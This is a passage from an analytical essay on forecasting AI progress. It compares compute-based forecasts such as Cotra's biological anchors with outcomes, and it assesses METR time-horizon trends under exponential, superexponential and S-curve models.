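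Kurzweil also published the formula for his double-exponential curve, so its acceleration can be tested separately. The formula gives 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000 and about 10¹⁶ in 2023, a gain of 22 doublings. From the same starting point, actual hardware gained 15 doublings in single precision and 17 in 8-bit arithmetic. An exponential with the formula's doubling time for 2000, 1.2 years, would have predicted 19. Both curves overestimated the growth, but the double exponential did so by more.

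Part of the explanation is that Kurzweil expected a switch to neural-network circuits that would be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation. Chipmakers did build such circuits, called tensor cores, but they increased speed only about 8-fold on the RTX 4090 and 30-fold on the H100, even counting the move from single precision to 8-bit arithmetic.

Machines did not reach human-level intelligence when supercomputers reached the estimated computing power of the brain. The supercomputers of 2005 mostly simulated physical processes, as Moravec had expected, and no program could yet hold an ordinary conversation. In 2012, when supercomputers passed Kurzweil's threshold, the main advance in AI was AlexNet, a neural network trained on two graphics cards to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2023 language models could write essays and short programs and pass many professional exams, but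 they were unreliable on long projects, and robots could not do ordinary housework.

Neither forecaster claimed that hardware would be enough. Kurzweil called it necessary but not sufficient, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, expected machines with 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after they became cheap. Both dates are still in the future, and they depend on judgements about software that can't be derived from hardware trends.

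### Counting the computing needed for training

A computer as powerful as the human brain is not enough, because an AI system must also be trained, which takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. Training GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would take a machine at Moravec's threshold more than 6,000 years. Moravec foresaw that large computers would train programs and robots would then run copies, but he suggested that the large computers would be about 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots. Training GPT-4 on such a computer would still have taken six years.

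In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, therefore estimated the total computing needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains her method. She used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOPs | Weight |
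|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network with the brain's processing power, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
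| Genome | the brain's processing power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | as much computing as all nervous systems did since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty.

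The medians already include adjustments. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOPs in 32 years, one ten-thousandth of the median for the lifetime anchor. Cotra raised that anchor because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, and because a low requirement would have implied that some existing system was probably already transformative.

She then forecast when a project could afford each amount. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the largest economy. Combining these trends with the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the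 numbers were "very much in flux". By August 2022 her own median had moved from 2050 to 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

### Effective compute and the forecast that failed

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so later training runs must be converted to their equivalent with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual measure, effective compute, as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the operations, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs with the new method is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs with the old method.

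*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on a 2025 review by John Crox to compare Cotra's forecasts with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* finds an even larger gap for a later model by Tom Davidson, with growth of about 12-fold a year instead of the predicted 2.5-fold.

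The error came largely from a single study, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, but Cotra assumed less because a narrow, well-defined test might exaggerate progress. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of her error came from the downward adjustment and the rest from the study. She had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

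The assumed growth rate of effective compute changes the forecast by a decade. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 300 billion times higher. If effective compute grows at a constant 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the anchor in 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, it does so in 2031. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put the measured rates into it.

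Faster growth also makes the exact target matter less. At 10.7-fold a year, four orders of magnitude take less than four years, compared with 33 years in the example with a 2.5-year doubling time. Even the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors take 13 years. This assumes that growth stays that fast, but spending cannot grow at its recent pace for much longer.

The anchors themselves are harder to check. At the measured rate, effective compute would have passed the median of the lifetime anchor around 2025. AI did not have the impact of the Industrial Revolution by then, which suggests that this median was too low and that Cotra was right to give the anchor little weight. Effective compute would reach the next anchor, the short-horizon network, around 2029. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the anchors fit how far AI still seems to be from human level, but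 it bases this on an impression rather than a test.

### Threefold or sixtyfold a year

Current estimates of algorithmic progress range even more widely, though *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study by Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also gives a threefold annual fall in the cost of developing a model, due to new training techniques and better data.

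The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates a much higher figure of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The estimate comes from a trend line fitted through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each method counts. The standard threefold estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, uses models from 2012 to 2023 and only the main phase of training. MIRI uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later phases. It also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Developers catching up can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models, which helps a company less when it is trying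 to reach a new level of capability.

Algorithmic progress alone would take 12.6 years to increase effective compute a millionfold if it improved threefold a year, 5 years at 16-fold and 3.4 years at 60-fold. The threefold rate suits Cotra's method better because transformative AI would be a new capability. The higher rates help estimate how soon other developers could afford to match it. A chart that joined the older estimates to the newer ones could show a false acceleration.

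### Is computing power the right yardstick?

The main objection to all these forecasts is that computing power does not produce intelligence without the right software. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser in the 1970s, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and joked that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

The worm *C. elegans* provides good evidence for this objection. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any modern phone can easily run simple models of 302 neurons. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons do, and faster computers don't directly provide that knowledge.

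Operations per second may also be a poor measure of what a brain does. They leave out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit AI systems and brain simulations before processing speed does. The researcher Eugene Izhikevich, for example, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. The measure also depends on the task. Moravec put a person's speed at general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, 10¹⁴ times below his estimate for the brain.

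Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's forecast because he distrusted its biological anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the new approach Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, and growth in computing had continued to improve AI in a fairly predictable way.

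That record is the strongest reply to the objection that hardware isn't enough. Moravec made an early version of this argument. He pointed out that from 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran on machines that executed about a million instructions per second. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful over those decades, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent the programmers their best hardware, and chess programs went from very weak play to beating the world champion. The programs also needed good ideas, but the number of move sequences they could examine rose ten-million-fold.

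Deep learning has a similar history. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many successful deep learning algorithms decades before they had enough computing power to make them competitive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in computing also drove the recent rise in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete.

Training weakens the objection further, because it turns computing and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Computing power is therefore a useful predictor of progress, but this doesn't mean that matching the brain's computing power will reliably produce human-level intelligence. The historical record also doesn't show how much of the progress came from computing, because spending and research staff grew and algorithms improved over the same years. A long slowdown in computing would help to separate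 these effects, though *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress would then slow too, because researchers could run fewer experiments.

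## Extrapolating what AI systems can do

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to guess how much of it human-level intelligence requires. A newer method avoids this guess by measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI model has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon has grown very fast since 2019, and forecasters disagree about the shape of its growth curve, much as they do about computing.

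### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) among others, introduced the method. METR collected software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. It timed skilled contractors on many of the tasks and estimated the time for the rest. An AI model then tries each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

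METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t = h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% one. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is close to this, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

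A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and the AI is usually several times faster. The AI has an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but not on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

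### From seven months to about four

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but people had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions.

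In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had also made the trend too steep, by raising the horizons of strong models and lowering those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress.

Other uncertainties are much larger. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Excluding the tasks whose text is public lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 7. The estimate would also fall from 12 hours to 9 if Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, even though the model would then be better. This is because its few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

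The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and the strongest models now fail few of its tasks. METR therefore warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the trend is still exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time agrees with other estimates from 2026, most of which are close to four months.

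### One exponential, a break or an acceleration

The simplest reading is a single exponential that doubles about every seven months. In METR's comparison of AI models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But later models have risen above the exponential trend.

A second possibility is that the doubling time changed once, around 2024, and has been roughly constant since. The table shows some of METR's January estimates, with the doubling time between each model and the one before it:

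| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 2.3 years |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 80 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 89 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 188 days |

The horizon barely grew for a year and then rose sharply when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. This looks more like a sudden change in the trend than a steadily shrinking doubling time. But single steps are very noisy. The interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and choosing different models would change the last column a great deal.

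The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, favoured superexponential growth in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. In one version of its model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The group argued that as tasks get longer, extending them further requires fewer new skills. Someone who can do one-day tasks may have to learn to plan before taking on a week's work, but someone who can run a one-month project probably needs to learn little more to run a two-month one. The group also argued that an AI able to do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

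The argument about skills is plausible for people, but AI models learn differently. Companies train them largely on tasks that a program can check, and feedback on a month-long project is slow and often ambiguous. Later doublings could therefore be harder to achieve.

The blogger titotal, a physicist, criticised the model in 2025 for having little support in the data and for a curve whose end date hardly depends on what AI can do today. The arithmetic bears out the second complaint. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, all of them together take

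4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at 12 hours or at one second. This is hyperbolic growth, with r = 1.15 in the growth equation, and it follows entirely from the assumed 10%.

The newest data are a weak test of this model. Under the model, a doubling time of 89 days at the start of 2026 should have shrunk to about 60 days by November, but the reported figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This doesn't refute the model, because METR has changed its tasks again and the two figures may cover different periods. But the result fits a break around 2024 better than continuing acceleration.

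### An S-curve that levelled off too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a slowdown at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the data for the 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. In their fit, growth stopped speeding up in absolute terms on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point.

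The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising this error, which depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR's exponential minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so it gives a 10% miss the same weight for a five-minute horizon as for a three-hour one. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

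A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Leading models had horizons of around 100 minutes on METR's old tasks in mid-2025, so this S-curve levels off at roughly three and a half hours. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, nearly five hours, on the same tasks, though the interval around that estimate included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed two months later at 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling.

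Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. While one component levels off, the other can rise fast enough to keep the product growing, so a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. In their fit, the inflection point is November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's old exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

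On the old trend, the horizon would have been about five hours in June 2026. In the forecasting model, reasoning is at half its ceiling by then, so the horizon can at most roughly double, to about ten hours. If recent AI systems do complete tasks that take a person a working week, their horizon is about four times that limit. The forecast of a plateau in 2026 has failed so far.

The idea behind it could still be right, because another breakthrough would add a third S-curve to the product. This makes the general model hard to test, since almost any continued growth can count as a new component. METR rejects S-curve fits because a ceiling can't be estimated from data that show no slowdown yet.

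### Epoch's index as a second series

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests and doesn't depend on human working times, also points to a break in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year instead of 8. Growth has been fairly steady since then. The index went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

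Progress that looks linear in points can be exponential by another measure. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks linear in Elo ratings, the standard scale for chess players, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Epoch's index can similarly rise in a straight line while the effective compute behind it grows exponentially. If 1% more training compute adds 0.065 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, 15 points a year correspond to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues arrive at the same tenfold increase by multiplying the trends in hardware, investment and algorithms.

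Progress may have sped up again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the AI blog thezvi, describes a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the gain to AI that does AI research.

The result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The public models show a jump at Claude Mythos Preview but otherwise no clear change of pace. Internal models matter for judging the real frontier, but adding them only at the end of a series can exaggerate the acceleration. If the older points are dated by public release and the newest by earlier internal dates, the line gets steeper for that reason alone. Even a real doubling could be a second break rather than the start of a smooth superexponential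 curve.

### The date of a month-long task

A projection from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, with a doubling time of four months, shows when the choice of curve matters. A month of work is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double log₂(167/12) = 3.8 times to reach that length.

With a constant doubling time of 4 months, this takes 3.8 × 4 = 15.2 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, so 3.8 doublings take 13.2 months.

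| Length of task | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | September 2026 | August 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | November 2027 |
| A century of work (200,000 hours) | October 2030 | August 2028 |
| Infinite | never | June 2029 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so its reported horizon of about a working week fits both columns. The two curves still reach month-long tasks only two months apart.

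The starting point matters more. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, a constant doubling time means AI reaches month-long tasks in October 2027 instead of May. The required reliability matters even more. If the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, it needs another 3.3 doublings, so AI would not complete 80% of month-long tasks until about June 2028.

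These dates also apply only to the kind of task that METR uses. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges most of this and adds that its contractors probably took longer than professionals who already know the project would.

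A constant error of this kind would move the dates but leave the doubling time unchanged. For example, if professionals needed only a third of the measured time, every horizon would be a third as long, and each date would be 1.6 doublings, or about six months, later.

A gap that widens over time would be more serious, and there is some evidence of one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real work is messier, and the tasks that AI completes are much shorter. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies.

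This is probably the best evidence against a simple extrapolation, because it concerns work people want done. Four months is short, though, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate at any given task length.

### How a horizon can become infinite

Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is 0.96^t, which falls to one half at 17 hours. If engineers cut the hourly risk by one percentage point every year, the horizon grows as follows:

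| Year | Risk of failure per hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 17 hours |
| 1 | 3% | 23 hours |
| 2 | 2% | 34 hours |
| 3 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 4 | 0% | infinite |

The time horizon follows a hyperbola to infinity even though the risk falls by the same amount each year. Nothing about the AI or the research has accelerated. Superexponential growth in the time horizon would therefore be poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

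The example simplifies the data, since GPT-5 always failed some tasks and always completed others of the same length. But it shows why Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI did tasks of this kind with perfect reliability, however long they were. The AI might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another AI might solve harder problems with less computing.

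Real systems may never become perfectly reliable. If the risk stopped falling at 0.1% an hour, the horizon would level off at about 690 hours, or four months of work, and the hyperbola would turn into an S-curve.

Current models are already much better at some tasks than at others. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR also tested judgement in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

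### What forecasters conclude

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that in December 2025 the group forecast AI that could do nearly all software development by itself in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, using a new model that added limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group later judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in *AI 2027* and expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 2029 and 2032.

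The group moved its forecast much earlier again in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Within a year, the forecast had shifted by several years in each direction. *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, disagrees with the group and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so the group's figure is presumably higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. The panel answered before METR's November results, and the institute thinks the median expert substantially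 underestimates progress.

In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The dates are about four years apart only because the definitions differ. Weakly general AI requires one system that can pass a set of language and school tests and learn a video game. The general AI system must also be capable of robotics, including assembling a model car from written instructions.

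The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is more demanding in another way. AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on its weakest skill. If AI's horizon for that skill is 100 times shorter than for software, it needs 6.6 more doublings, which add a little over two years at four months each.

This is too little to explain a gap between 2027 and 2050. The choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time explains even less, since it shifts the projected date for century-long tasks by only about two years. The horizon would reach a century only in 2050 if it doubled about every 20 months, a fifth of the recent pace. Forecasters who expect AGI around 2050 must believe either that the trend will slow sharply, for example when spending on computing can no longer grow so fast, or that success at METR's tasks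 is little evidence of some of the abilities that professionals need.
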